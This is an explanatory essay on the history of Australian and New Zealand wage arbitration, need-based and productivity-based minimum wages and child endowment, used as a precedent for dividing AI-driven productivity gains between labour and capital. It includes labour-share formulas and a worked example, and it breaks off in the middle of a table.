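# Wage arbitration and award systems as precedents for sharing productivity gains from AI

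## Wage arbitration and labour's share of income

In wage arbitration, a public tribunal hears unions and employers, then sets wages and conditions that employers must by law observe. Many governments have used it temporarily, as in wartime, or for particular services such as railways and hospitals. New Zealand from 1894 and Australia from 1904 made it the normal way of setting pay. For most of the twentieth century, their tribunals set minimum rates for most wage earners, based on workers' needs, changes in prices and national output. Both countries dismantled most of this system towards the end of the century. Wage arbitration is relevant again because AI may greatly increase output while most of the extra income goes to the owners of capital, and the tribunals regularly decided how to divide growing output between wages and profits.

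### How a tribunal made an award

In the Australian federal system, a case began with a dispute. A union served a list of demands, known as a log of claims, on the employers in its industry. Once the employers refused or ignored it, a dispute existed in law, even if nobody had stopped work. Either side could then take the matter to the tribunal without the other's agreement, which is one reason people called the system compulsory.

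The tribunal first tried to conciliate, calling both sides to a conference and pressing them to settle. If that failed, it held a hearing much like a civil trial, in which advocates called witnesses, submitted evidence on rents, prices and profits, and cross-examined each other's experts. A judge then decided the case. In New Zealand, unions and employers each nominated one member to sit with the judge.

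The result was an award, a legally binding document that listed the minimum rate for each kind of job, along with standard hours, overtime and other conditions. It worked more like a statute for one trade than like a contract. An employer whom it covered owed the award rate to every worker in those jobs, union member or not, and in New Zealand the Court could extend an award to firms that had taken no part in the case. Employers were free to pay more. A worker could not lawfully agree to take less. If an employer underpaid, the worker could sue for the difference, and a union or a government inspector could ask a court to impose a fine. (Australia's federal tribunal was itself the Court until 1956. After that a Commission made the awards and a separate court enforced them.)

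In return for access to arbitration, unions had to register, which opened their rules and finances to official supervision. In 1904 the Australian parliament also made striking over an interstate dispute an offence with a penalty of up to £1,000, but workers continued to strike.

### The strikes behind the Acts of 1894 and 1904

Both Acts came out of a defeat for the unions. In August 1890 Australian shipowners told a union of ships' officers that they would discuss pay only if it cut its ties with the Melbourne Trades Hall, the city's federation of unions. The officers walked off. Seamen, wharf labourers and coal miners followed, and the strike spread to New Zealand. The underlying dispute was over whether employers had to deal with unions at all. Employers' associations claimed "freedom of contract", the right to hire anyone on whatever terms that person would accept, and would not meet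 the unions. Colonial governments sent police and soldiers to protect strikebreakers, and by November the strike had collapsed. Queensland's shearers lost a strike in 1891 and Broken Hill's miners lost one in 1892, while a depression left many people willing to work for whatever wage they could get.

Unions concluded that they could not win strikes while governments backed employers, so they turned to parliament. Labour candidates won 35 seats in New South Wales in 1891. Liberal reformers, and a public that had gone short of coal and shipping, also wanted a substitute for the strike, for their own reasons. Compulsory arbitration was contentious, but the failure of a voluntary scheme in New South Wales strengthened the case for it. The scheme, set up in 1892, settled very little because employers who expected to win had no reason to take part.

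New Zealand legislated before Australia, in 1894, when William Pember Reeves, Minister of Labour in a Liberal government that had taken office with union support, carried the Industrial Conciliation and Arbitration Act. One of the Act's declared purposes was to encourage the formation of unions, because the system needed organised parties to appear before it. The Australian colonies federated in 1901 under a constitution that gave the national parliament power over arbitration only in disputes "extending beyond the limits of any one State". Two governments, Alfred Deakin's and Chris Watson's, lost office over the bill to use that power in 1904 before parliament passed the Commonwealth Conciliation and Arbitration Act that December. Neither country's parliament told the judges how to work out a wage. In Australia, Justice H. B. Higgins supplied a method in the Harvester decision of 1907, which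 started from a worker's needs.

### When labour's share stays constant

Whatever standard a tribunal used, its decisions helped to divide the country's income between the people who worked and the people who owned. The usual measure of that division is the labour share: the wage times the number of workers, divided by the value of what they produce. With $w$ for the wage, $L$ for the number of workers, $P$ for the price of output and $Y$ for its quantity,

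$$\lambda = \frac{wL}{PY} = \frac{w/P}{Y/L}$$

The right-hand side is the real wage divided by output per worker, so the share stays constant only if the two grow at the same rate. If output per worker rises by 2 per cent a year and the real wage by 1 per cent, workers are better off every year, yet a labour share that started at 60 per cent falls to about 47 per cent after 25 years. The Australian economist Bill Mitchell, in *Real wages in Australia decline for the third consecutive quarter*, treats the constant share as a matter of equity, and holds that until the 1980s Australian workers received the gains from productivity growth as higher living standards.

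Labour's share depends on wages measured against the prices of what firms sell, so Greenwell (2025) uses this "producer real wage" to study the decline in Australia's labour share. Workers care more about the prices of what they buy. If imported oil becomes more expensive, for example, households can lose purchasing power while labour's share of domestic output stays the same.

### Where the share stands

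The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of output in the United States at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is a preliminary estimate from 5 November and covers nonfarm business, about three quarters of the economy. Over the preceding year, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent and hourly pay by 1.0 per cent after consumer-price inflation. If firms' selling prices rose in step with consumer prices, that gap would lower labour's share by roughly 0.6 of a percentage point in a year.

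A second official measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which is all income earned in the country. This ratio was 49.6 per cent in the same quarter on Commerce Department data, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which it falls below half. The ratio is lower than the Bureau's measure partly because gross domestic income includes the rent that statisticians impute to homeowners, which the Bureau leaves out of business output.

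Australia's labour share is usually measured as the wages share of total factor income, which excludes net taxes on production. The Fair Work Commission, the present-day wage tribunal, tracks this measure in reports such as *Statistical report—Annual Wage Review 2025* (2025). *The return of profit push inflation* (2026), an analysis of official national accounts by the Australia Institute, a think tank, gives a more recent figure but measures wages and superannuation (compulsory employer contributions to retirement accounts) as a share of GDP. It put that share at 48.5 per cent, as the trade magazine HRD reported in *Wages not driving Australia's renewed inflation, new analysis shows*. Net taxes make up roughly a tenth of Australian GDP, so the same wage bill is something like 53 or 54 per cent of total factor income. This is close to the American 53.0 only by coincidence, since the American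 figure omits government and includes an allowance for the labour of the self-employed.

Labour's share of income is moving in quite different directions in the two countries. Statisticians track it with real unit labour costs, which rise and fall with it. In Australia these costs rose by 3.8, 2.1 and 0.7 per cent in the three financial years to June 2026, a total of nearly 7 per cent, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian System of National Accounts, 2025-26 financial year* (2026). They then levelled off, falling 0.2 per cent over the year to September 2026, according to the Bureau's *Australian National Accounts* (2026). Over the same year, employees' total pay rose 5.5 per cent and GDP in current prices rose 5.3 per cent, according to its media release, *Australian economy grew 0.3% in the September quarter* (2026).

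### How much of the change is due to AI

AI has probably contributed little so far to the decline in labour's share of income in the United States, though no source cited here estimates its contribution. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites a fall from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, before generative AI came into wide use. These levels are not comparable with the 53.0 per cent in the current series, which is based on different statistics. The explanations the paper lists from earlier research include technology in general, globalisation, the rise of dominant firms, weaker unions and an ageing workforce.

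Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, explains the recent record lows in labour's share similarly. He attributes the productivity gains behind them mainly to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring after the pandemic and capital spending, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. In his account, AI's contribution up to September 2026 was to concentrate gains further in a few large firms. He also said that labour's share could fall below 50 per cent. The official productivity figures are consistent with his explanation of the gains. American output per hour has grown by a little over 2 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but about the same as the average since 1947.

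However, Minniti and colleagues (2025), cited in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), found that AI development lowers labour's share of income across European regions. AI may therefore already have an effect that is too small to dominate national figures.

Australia's rising share is only weak evidence against an AI effect, even though Australian firms could buy the same software as American ones. Australia's export prices fell relative to its import prices in each of those three years, by 6.3 per cent in the first, which reduces profits and raises labour's share even without wage growth. When export prices rose by 2.3 per cent relative to import prices in the September quarter of 2026, real unit labour costs fell by 1.2 per cent. Output per hour had also barely grown in three years, so there was little productivity gain to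 divide.

### Two views of what AI will do

Growiec and colleagues expect labour's share to collapse, on one condition. In their model physical capital (machines, including chips and robots) needs instructions, which can come from human cognitive work $H$ or from AI. The two combine into a total cognitive input

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

Here $\beta$ is a weight and $\omega$ measures how well AI can substitute for people. If $\omega$ is negative, $S$ requires both AI and human work. Adding more AI shrinks the term $AI^{\omega}$ towards zero, so the amount of human work limits $S$. If $\omega$ is positive, AI alone can supply $S$, and the human share of $S$ shrinks towards zero as AI grows.

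They work through three scenarios. Where AI remains a tool, people stay scarce, so labour keeps a stable, positive share of income, while AI's own share goes to zero once AI is abundant. Where AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and spending follows them because everything else has become cheap. Labour's share again settles at a positive level, but that can take a long time, and AI's owners take a larger share in the meantime. Where AI can do every essential task, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, so its owners' share tends to 100 per cent and labour's tends to zero. Most of the rest of their paper surveys taxes and transfers that might address this last outcome.

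These statements describe where income ends up, without dates or magnitudes, and Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave market structure and preferences open in their model. Wages could remain well above zero even as labour's share of income tends to zero, if output grows fast enough. Growiec and colleagues also note that whether people end up unemployed depends partly on whether they will work for the wage on offer.

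Autor and Kausik argue that a fall in labour's share can raise wages. The wage equals labour's share times output per worker, so a technology that cuts the share still raises the wage if it increases output per worker by a larger percentage. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), the share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. More automation raises wages when labour's share is above that level and lowers them when it is below.

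They then fitted a standard production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other rich countries from 1995 to about 2021. They estimate that in all twelve countries labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages. For the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4, for example) goes with a 2.4 per cent rise in the hourly wage, and the falling share accounts for about 16 per cent of real wage growth over the period. Growth in technology and in capital per worker explains most of the rest. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6 per cent.

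This finding may not carry over to AI. The American data stop in 2019, and the estimates describe small movements around past shares. In the proof itself, the wage is zero when labour's share is zero, so a falling share raises wages only up to a point. The finding therefore conflicts less with Growiec and colleagues than the headlines suggest, because it concerns modest declines from today's level, while their paper concerns the last stages of the decline. Autor and Kausik also say they would expect a falling share to lower wages directly if firms are using market power to take a larger share of income. Daco put American corporate margins at a record 14.9 per cent of GDP in mid-2026, which is what one would expect if firms had market power, though it does not prove that they do.

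### A worked economy

A small made-up economy can show what a given wage rule would do. Its 100 workers are each paid 60 and together produce 10,000, so wages total 6,000 and labour's share is 60 per cent. AI then doubles output to 20,000, while prices and total wages stay the same. This could have affected the workers in two quite different ways.

| | Before AI | Lagging-pay case | Lost-jobs case |
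|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with a job | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Wage of each | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Workers with no wage | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total wages | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Output | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Output per employed worker | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Income of owners | 4,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 30% | 30% |

Labour's share halves in both cases, and the owners collect the whole gain of 10,000. In the lagging-pay case, everybody still works and each worker produces twice as much, but the wage has not risen. Doubling it to 120 would bring the share back to 60 per cent and benefit every worker. In the lost-jobs case, pay has already doubled, and the share has fallen because there are fewer jobs. Raising the wage again, to 240, would also restore a share of 60 per cent, but all of the increase would go to the 50 people still in work.

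The lost-jobs case also shows a limit of Autor and Kausik's wage measure, which is pay per hour actually worked. A labour share of 30 per cent times output per worker of 400 gives a wage of 120, so their formula would show wages doubling even though half the workforce earns nothing.

Growiec and colleagues expect that people whose jobs AI can do completely will earn no more than it costs to have AI do them. If that cost is 60 in the example economy, a tribunal that ordered firms to pay 120 might turn the lagging-pay case into the lost-jobs case. Each mechanism below therefore has to raise the pay of the 100 who still have work in the lagging-pay case and get some income to the 50 who have no work in the lost-jobs case.

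## Pay set by need

Need became the standard for Australian wages through a tariff law. In 1906 Alfred Deakin's government protected makers of farm machinery with import duties, including £12 on each grain harvester. It also put an excise duty of £6 on every harvester made in Australia, but exempted manufacturers that paid "fair and reasonable" wages. Deakin called the policy New Protection. According to *Responsible government in the Dominions*, a legal treatise of the period, it aimed to give workers a share of what manufacturers gained from the tariff. The exemption was a substantial incentive, since the duty on one harvester, 120 shillings, equalled an extra shilling a day for one labourer over 20 six-day weeks.

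### The Harvester decision

H. V. McKay, whose Sunshine factory outside Melbourne made harvesters, applied for the exemption in 1907, and the unions opposed him. The Act did not define "fair and reasonable", so Justice Higgins, president of the federal Arbitration Court, had to decide what it meant. He reasoned that a bargain could not be fair if the worker had accepted low pay to avoid starvation, so he based the wage on "the normal needs of the average employee" in a civilised community, including the need to support a family. The wage had to cover food, shelter, clothing, "frugal comfort" and some provision for "evil days", meaning sickness and unemployment, for which there was then no public benefit.

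Higgins set the wage without regard to profits. McKay had conceded that he could afford fair wages, and Higgins held that a firm had to pay them whether its profits were nil or 100 per cent, just as it had to pay for its raw materials.

The evidence of need was thin. Harvey (2017) describes how eleven households gave their weekly budgets, mostly through the wives. The husbands were skilled tradesmen or union officials, and none was a labourer. The Fair Work Commission's *Waltzing Matilda and the Sunshine Harvester Factory*, a history of the early Court, reprints the figures. Spending ranged from 38 shillings a week, for an iron moulder with a wife and one child, to nearly 59 shillings for an engine driver's family with seven children. The households averaged 3.2 children, which fits the family of "about five" that Higgins assumed but not the country as a whole. A later judge of the same Court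 thought 1.6 children per family was closer to the truth.

Higgins put the weekly expenditure of a labourer's home at 32 shillings and 5 pence, then fixed the wage at 7 shillings a day, or 42 shillings for a six-day week. McKay had been paying his labourers 6 shillings a day. Nine of the eleven households spent more than 42 shillings, and one of the two that managed on less owned its house. Hamilton (2022), in *The History of the Australian Minimum Wage*, finds no arithmetical link between the budgets and the wage. Existing pay rates probably mattered more. In effect, Higgins took the rate good employers paid and justified it by need. Melbourne's city council and many other public bodies already paid labourers at least 7 shillings a day, while unskilled men then earned about 33 shillings a week on average.

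The High Court struck the Act down in June 1908, by three votes to two, after McKay refused to pay the duty and the government sued. The majority thought the excise was really a way of regulating wages, which the constitution left to the states. As *Responsible government in the Dominions* explains, they also held that even if the excise was a genuine tax, the Act broke a rule that tax laws may deal only with tax. Higgins, who also sat on the High Court, dissented along with Isaac Isaacs, as the Dominion's *The New Protection* (1908) reported from New Zealand. The ruling was about how Australia divides power between its governments, and the scheme ended before anyone could find out whether a tax concession tied to wages would work as economic policy.

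### From one factory to most awards

Higgins kept the wage of 42 shillings a week but changed its legal basis. From 1908 he wrote it into awards made under the Arbitration Act of 1904, starting with ships' cooks, bakers and butchers, and it became known as the basic wage. Skilled workers received a margin on top, usually judged against the metal fitter's margin of 3 shillings a day, three-sevenths of the labourer's 7. In a 1909 case over the mines at Broken Hill, Higgins accepted that skilled men might give up some of their margin to keep a struggling enterprise going, but he treated the basic wage as not negotiable.

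The Harvester wage spread slowly, because the federal Court could act only in interstate disputes and had made just 20 awards by 1914. Most workers who had a legal minimum got it from state bodies, and for a labourer this was often 36 shillings. In Victoria, boards of employers and workers with a neutral chairman covered three-quarters of manufacturing workers by 1920, according to *Australian Wage Policy* (Hancock, 2013). The Harvester wage became a national minimum only in the 1920s, when the state tribunals moved up to the federal rate. The Fair Work Commission cites an estimate that awards covered 6.7 per cent of the workforce in 1913 and 58.9 per cent in 1929.

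### The royal commission of 1920

By that time prices had roughly doubled. The Court had begun adjusting the basic wage for inflation in 1913, using the government's new retail price index, but usually only when an award came up for review. By 1920 the basic wage bought about 77 per cent of what 42 shillings had bought in 1907. Billy Hughes's government had by then appointed a royal commission under Albert Piddington, a lawyer, to find out what a man, his wife and three children under fourteen needed to live in reasonable comfort, and how to keep the wage in line with prices.

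Piddington's inquiry was far more thorough than the Harvester case. The commissioners considered three possible standards, which were bare poverty, subsistence, and "health and comfort", and chose the highest. They then specified and priced the goods. The house had to have five rooms, a bath and a copper for boiling laundry. Clothes had to wear well, though fashion did not count. A man needed 3,500 calories a day. In Melbourne the weekly cost came to:

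| Item | Shillings and pence per week |
|---|---|
| Rent | 20s 6d |
| Clothing | 29s 0d |
| Food | 46s 1½d |
| Everything else, from fuel and union dues to dentistry and newspapers | 20s 10½d |
| Total | 116s 6d |

(There were 12 pence to the shilling. Hamilton gives the Melbourne total as 115 shillings.)

The government's statistician, G. H. Knibbs, told Hughes that the country could not pay the recommended wage, because even if Australia divided everything it produced equally, profits included, each share would be less than that wage. Piddington himself advised that adopting his figure as the minimum would raise labour costs by about 62 per cent and ruin manufacturers who exported.

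In 1921 the gas workers' union asked the Court to adopt the commission's figure anyway. Justice Charles Powers refused. He said the Court had no "fairy wand" to compel employment at higher wages, and that such an increase would cause more unemployment, above all among workers on the basic wage. He also noted that Australia's general standard of living had never been as high as the one the commissioners had priced. He adjusted the Harvester wage for inflation, to 82 shillings, and added 3 shillings for a reason explained below. The new basic wage was 85 shillings, or 73 per cent of what the commission had found a family needed.

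Knibbs's objection went beyond profits, because no redistribution can raise the average wage above average output. But part of the problem was how the commission had defined need. A wage sufficient for three children, paid to every man, would have covered far more children than existed. Powers made this point about family size in the same case, and his figure of 1.6 children undermined Higgins's assumption. Meeting the needs of actual families would therefore have cost less than Knibbs's comparison implied, but the Court could not set each man's pay according to the number of his children.

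### Quarterly indexation, 1921 to 1953

The Court did adopt automatic adjustment, which the commission had also recommended. From 1921 it revised the basic wage every three months in line with prices, and from 1923 its awards contained a clause that made the change without any hearing. The arithmetic, set out in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Wages and Hours*, started from Melbourne in 1907, when the price index stood at 875 and the Harvester wage was 42 shillings. An index of 1,000 was therefore worth 48 shillings, and in any later quarter

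$$W = 48 \times \frac{I}{1000}$$

where $W$ is the weekly basic wage in shillings and $I$ is the latest index number.

Suppose that the index rises from 1,700 to 1,750 in a quarter.

1. The government statistician publishes the new index, which at that time covered food, groceries and rent.
2. The formula gives a basic wage of 81 shillings and 7 pence at the old index and 84 shillings at the new one.
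3. From the start of the next quarter, employers pay every labourer under the award 2 shillings and 5 pence more.
4. If the index falls back to 1,700, the clause takes the 2 shillings and 5 pence away again.

Margins did not move with the index. A fitter with a margin of 36 shillings got the same 2 shillings and 5 pence as the labourer, a smaller percentage of a larger wage. Until the Court next reviewed the margins, inflation therefore narrowed the percentage gap between skilled and unskilled pay, and falling prices widened it.

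Powers awarded an extra 3 shillings to make up for the delay in adjusting wages to prices. Each adjustment came some months after prices rose, so during inflation workers were always paid at last quarter's prices. The "Powers 3 shillings" covered the difference in advance. Employers objected, correctly, that it would also raise the real wage once inflation stopped. The Court kept it in place until 1934, even when prices fell.

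Indexation protected purchasing power much better than occasional reviews had. According to figures in the Fair Work Commission's history, the real basic wage (1907 = 100) was between 77 and 96 from 1913 to 1920, and between 106 and 113 from 1922 to 1930, though the compiler warned that the early figures may be inaccurate. In theory the wage should have stayed close to 100. The Powers 3 shillings would explain about four points of the excess, but Hamilton says nobody has fully explained why the real wage moved at all.

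The formula only kept the wage in line with prices, but the Court could also raise the real wage by changing the value of an index number. In 1946, after a hearing, it raised the unit it used from 81 shillings to 87, which took the average basic wage in the six state capitals from 93 shillings to 100. The Court overrode the formula with a general wage cut in 1931, and abolished automatic adjustment in 1953 because it had come to base the wage on what the economy could afford.

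### Workers who got less, or nothing

The Harvester case involved only men's jobs, so Higgins did not have to decide what a woman needed until 1912, when a rural workers' union brought a claim for fruit pickers and packers. He set the same rate for men and women pickers, a shilling an hour, because otherwise employers would have replaced the men with women. The packers were all women, and he set their rate at ninepence. He reasoned that a man had a legal duty to maintain his family and a woman usually did not, so her wage needed to cover only her own food, shelter and clothing.

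In 1919 he fixed the basic wage for women in the clothing trades at 35 shillings when the men's was 65. This ratio, 54 per cent, was the norm for women's jobs until after the Second World War. Women's margins were usually lower too. In a 1928 textile award, the margin for cutting cloth with an electric cutter was 10 shillings for a man and 4 shillings and 6 pence for a woman. In 1950 the Court raised the female basic wage to 75 per cent of the male one.

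The reasoning was inconsistent with how the Court treated single men, who received a wage meant to support a wife and three children. Official figures for 1911 classed 109,261 women in industrial work as breadwinners, but most of them did not get equal pay. Although the Court claimed to set pay by need, in practice it set a rate for each sex. Higgins defended this by arguing that employers could not be expected to know every employee's domestic circumstances.

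Some federal awards, including the one for cattle stations, exempted employers from paying Aboriginal workers the award rate. The Commission removed the cattle station exemption in the Cattle Industry Case of 1966, and its decision led to the removal of all the others. It suggested that station owners could instead apply for permits to pay less to individual workers they considered slow.

In 1972 the Commission decided that award rates should depend on the work, not the worker's sex. This left the family wage without a logical basis, because a husband and wife on the same rate could not each be paid for supporting the same family. In 1974 the Commission dropped the family component from the minimum wage and said that meeting family needs was mainly a task for governments.

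### Child endowment

Governments had been taking over the cost of raising children for decades. The federal government began to pay child endowment, a regular allowance for each child, to its own public servants in November 1920, the month the royal commission reported. New South Wales introduced a scheme for the general public in July 1927. The state's tribunal could then set a wage to support a man, his wife and one child, with the endowment helping to support any other children.

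A national scheme took longer. The Australian Bureau of Statistics records that the prime minister rejected one in 1929 because he would not fund it entirely from taxes and thought that whoever ran it also had to control the basic wage, which the federal government did not. The Court kept asking for a scheme, and said in 1931 that endowment seemed to be the only way to fix a basic wage fairly.

Robert Menzies's government finally announced a scheme of child payments in January 1941. Three weeks later the Arbitration Court refused the unions' claim for a higher basic wage, mainly because the economic outlook was uncertain. Chief Judge Beeby remarked that shifting some national income towards families with more than one child would benefit the country and make later wage decisions much simpler. From July the government paid 5 shillings a week for each child under 16 after the first. The money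 went directly to the mother, according to Find and Connect, a website on the history of Australian children's homes. There was no means test, and she did not need a working husband to qualify.

The government raised most of the money from employers through a 2½ per cent payroll tax. *Aiding Family Man*, a March 1941 report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, put the expected cost at about £13 million a year. Some members of the governing parties were hostile to the tax, but the Labor opposition backed the government unanimously, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Child Endowment* (1941).

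Another newspaper report, Papers Past's *Child Endowment*, says that four months into the scheme the government was paying £220,000 a week, or about £11.4 million a year, for 881,000 children in 468,000 families. For the tax to cover all of this, employers would have had to pay wages of about £460 million, more than half of Australia's GDP in 1939. The tax therefore plausibly paid for most of the scheme but not all of it.

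A family with three children received 10 shillings a week in endowment, about an eighth of the average basic wage at the end of 1939. This cost much less than giving that family the same amount through the basic wage, which would have meant paying it to every man on the basic wage, with or without children. It is less clear how much of the money came out of profits. Employers paid the tax, but the Court had refused a wage increase eight weeks before the House of Representatives passed the tax, so workers may have paid for part of the endowment through wages they would otherwise have received.

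Child endowment had no equivalent of the quarterly adjustment. From 1950, when parliament added 5 shillings for the first child, until the end of 1963, a family with three children received 25 shillings a week. Over those years the average basic wage rose from about 162 shillings to 292, so the family's endowment fell from 15 per cent of the basic wage to under 9 per cent.

Child endowment also excluded some of the people the wage system had excluded. Parliament did not extend the payments to Aboriginal children on missions until 1942, and in the 1960s the scheme still excluded Aboriginal people whom officials classed as "nomadic or primitive". A family allowance replaced endowment in 1976.

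### The minimum wage since 1907

Hamilton, a former deputy president of the Fair Work Commission, traced the minimum wage from Harvester to 2018. All amounts here are in 2018 Australian dollars.

| Year | Minimum weekly wage | GDP per head | Minimum as a multiple of average full-time earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 315 | 15,979 | 1.16 |
| 1927 | 356 | 16,145 | 0.90 |
| 1947 | 371 | 18,334 | 0.76 |
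| 1977 | 606 | 36,876 | 0.52 |
| 2018 | 719 | 73,439 | 0.46 |

Over the whole period the real minimum wage rose by 128 per cent and real GDP per head by 360 per cent. Hamilton cautions that the early statistics are uncertain, and that the 1907 wage applied to a single large factory that had admitted it could pay, whereas the later figures are national minimums. Hamilton also notes that workers have become more skilled, so fewer would be expected to earn the minimum. Early award rates were usually what workers were actually paid, and the economy was then less open to foreign trade.

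The Harvester rate had become general by 1927, so measuring from that year avoids relying on a single factory's wage, and the result changes little. From 1927 to 2018 the real minimum wage rose by 102 per cent and GDP per head by 355 per cent. Between 1927 and 1947, when the wage was mostly indexed to prices each quarter, the real minimum rose by 4 per cent and GDP per head by 14 per cent, as one would expect of a price-indexed wage. The series follows the male rate until the male and female rates were equalised, so it understates women's gains. A woman on 54 per cent of the basic wage in 1927 would have had about 192 dollars a week, and the minimum in 2018 was nearly four times that.

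None of this shows that labour's share of income fell. Average earnings in the same table rose by 474 per cent, more than GDP per head, so on these figures the lowest-paid fell behind other workers as well as owners. But that comparison is shaky because the earnings series covers only manufacturing until the late 1960s and all industries after that.

### Need-based pay in the worked economy

In the lagging-pay case, prices do not change, so a wage indexed to prices stays at 60 and labour's share still halves.

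Indexation could even take a gain away from workers. Suppose AI doubles output and prices halve, so the total value of output remains 10,000. If employers kept paying each worker 60, workers could buy twice as much, and labour's share would still be 60 per cent. Under a clause like the one from 1923, which adjusted wages down as well as up, the wage would fall to 30. Workers could buy only as much as before, and owners would receive the whole gain.

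A tribunal could share the gain by raising its estimate of what people need. The royal commission's figure was 37 per cent above the wage Powers awarded. The same percentage increase would raise the wage in the worked economy from 60 to about 82. Before AI, that wage would have used 82 per cent of output and cut the owners' income by more than half. After AI, it would use 41 per cent, and the owners would still have almost three times their original income. The objection that stopped the Court in 1921 is therefore much weaker when output doubles. However, employers could still replace workers who cost 82 with AI that costs less.

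In the lost-jobs case, a minimum wage of 60 or 82 makes no difference, because the 50 people still employed already earn 120 and the other 50 have no employer.

Child endowment would reach those 50 people if they had children, since it depended on having a child to look after and not on having a job. Its weak point is the payroll tax. At 2.5 per cent, the tax raises 150 when total wages are 6,000. Total wages don't change after AI, so the tax still raises 150, but this falls from 1.5 to 0.75 per cent of output. Divided among the 50 people without work, it would give them 3 each. The tax also makes each worker slightly more expensive to employ, which is counterproductive when firms are replacing workers.

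Paying each of the 50 people the old wage of 60 would cost 3,000. Raising that much would take a payroll tax of 50 per cent or a tax of about 21 per cent on the owners' income of 14,000. The tax base matters even at the modest scale of 1941. Before AI, the government could have raised the same 150 by taxing the owners' income of 4,000 at 3.75 per cent. After AI, that rate would raise 525.

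## Pay set by national productivity

A wage that only follows prices gives workers no share of the gain when they produce more. From 1931 Australia's Arbitration Court relied increasingly on capacity to pay, the standard that wages should be as high as the whole economy, rather than any single firm, can sustain. Judges had reasoned this way before, as Powers did when he refused the royal commission's wage in 1921. In 1941 Chief Judge Beeby said that economic possibilities had ultimately "always been the determining factor", according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics.

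### From need to capacity

The Court first used the principle to cut wages. Export prices collapsed in 1930, and employers wanted pay to fall faster than the quarterly price formula was already lowering it. In January 1931 the Court took 10 per cent off every award rate, including margins, but kept the formula. In its reasons, reprinted by Hamilton, the Court said that Australia was losing some £40 million a year in export income and that everyone had to "adapt themselves to the fundamental fall in national income". *The Australian Basic Wage Case of 1930-1931* reports that economists played an important part in the inquiry, that the Court acted against the government's wishes, and that this was the only general wage cut in the whole period of central wage-setting. The Court refused to reverse the cut in 1932 and 1933. In 1934 it restored the 10 per cent in most industries but dropped the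 Powers 3 shillings.

By 1937 the same reasoning favoured the unions, who asked for about 10 shillings more. The judgment, reprinted in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Labour, Wages and Prices*, treats the case as the reverse of the 1931 case. Output per factory worker at constant prices had risen from £208 in 1928-29 to £228 in 1934-35. Men's average wages had meanwhile fallen by about 18 per cent and prices by 16 per cent, so real wages were slightly lower than before the depression.

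The Court called its own economic witness, Brian Reddaway, who argued that a wage rise would also steady the economy. If pay stayed low, he said, firms would expect rising profits and expand too much, leading to a boom and then a slump. The employers replied with a statement by an economist who preferred to remain anonymous.

The Court gave half of what the unions wanted, as a separate payment. It kept the price-indexed wage, which it renamed the "needs" portion, and added a fixed "prosperity" loading of 6 shillings in Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane and 4 shillings in Adelaide, Perth and Hobart. The lower figure was partly meant to stop South Australia's car-body makers from moving east. The average loading of 5 shillings added about 7 per cent to the needs portion. Since the loading did not rise with prices, inflation reduced its value, and by late 1950 it added less than 4 per cent.

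In October 1950 a majority of the Commonwealth Court of Conciliation and Arbitration raised the basic wage by £1 a week, or about 14 per cent, while Chief Judge Kelly thought no increase was justified. The Court's *Basic Wage Inquiry 1949-1950* lists among the issues the economy's capacity to sustain a higher standard of living and the inflation that redistributing national income might cause. This time the Court indexed the whole basic wage, including the £1 and the old loading. Prices then surged during the Korean War, when world demand for wool was very strong. By 1953 the quarterly adjustments had raised the basic wage by 46 per cent in under three years, from 162 shillings to 236.

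### Why the Court ended indexation in 1953

In 1952 employers asked the Court to lower the basic wage, lengthen the working week and delete the adjustment clauses from awards. The unions asked for a higher basic wage. In September 1953 the Court agreed only to delete the clauses. It said the basic wage should be the highest the community as a whole could sustain, and that nobody could assume this amount would rise and fall with prices.

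The judges' main example was foreign trade. Much of Australia's income depended on export and import prices that no Australian authority controlled. The price of wool roughly halved in the season after its 1950-51 peak, so the same amount of wool bought fewer imports. Consumer prices kept rising, so a wage tied to them took a larger share of a smaller national income.

The Court told both sides to argue future cases from seven indicators of the whole economy: employment, investment, production and productivity, overseas trade, overseas balances, the competitive position of manufacturing, and retail trade. It did not give them weights, so different judges might respond to rising productivity and falling exports with a wage increase, a wage cut or no change.

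The unions gave a reasonable answer in 1961. They argued that capacity usually grows, so the tribunal could assume it would at least hold steady between hearings, and employers could apply for a change if it fell. Without indexation, workers bore the cost of each delay.

Today's Fair Work Commission still considers the state of the economy when it sets wages. In 2026 it raised award rates by 4.75 per cent, with a special increase for the two lowest grades, according to the law firm Holding Redlich. The Commission acknowledged that a real increase would have required well over 5 per cent, but decided that economic conditions weighed against one.

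### The prices-plus-productivity rule

The labour-share formula turns capacity to pay into a calculation. Labour's share is the real wage divided by output per worker. Suppose that over a year money wages grow at the rate $g$, prices at the rate $\pi$ and output per worker at the rate $q$. The old share $\lambda$ then becomes

$$\lambda' = \lambda\,\frac{1+g}{(1+\pi)(1+q)}$$

The share stays the same only if the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, which requires

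$$g = (1+\pi)(1+q) - 1 \approx \pi + q$$

Money wages must therefore rise by inflation plus the growth of output per worker. Suppose that a worker on 60 makes 100 units that sell for 1 each. The next year prices rise by 3 per cent and output per worker by 2 per cent, so the worker's output is worth 105.06. Four possible wage rules give these results:

| Rule | New wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
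| No increase | 60.00 | 57.1% |
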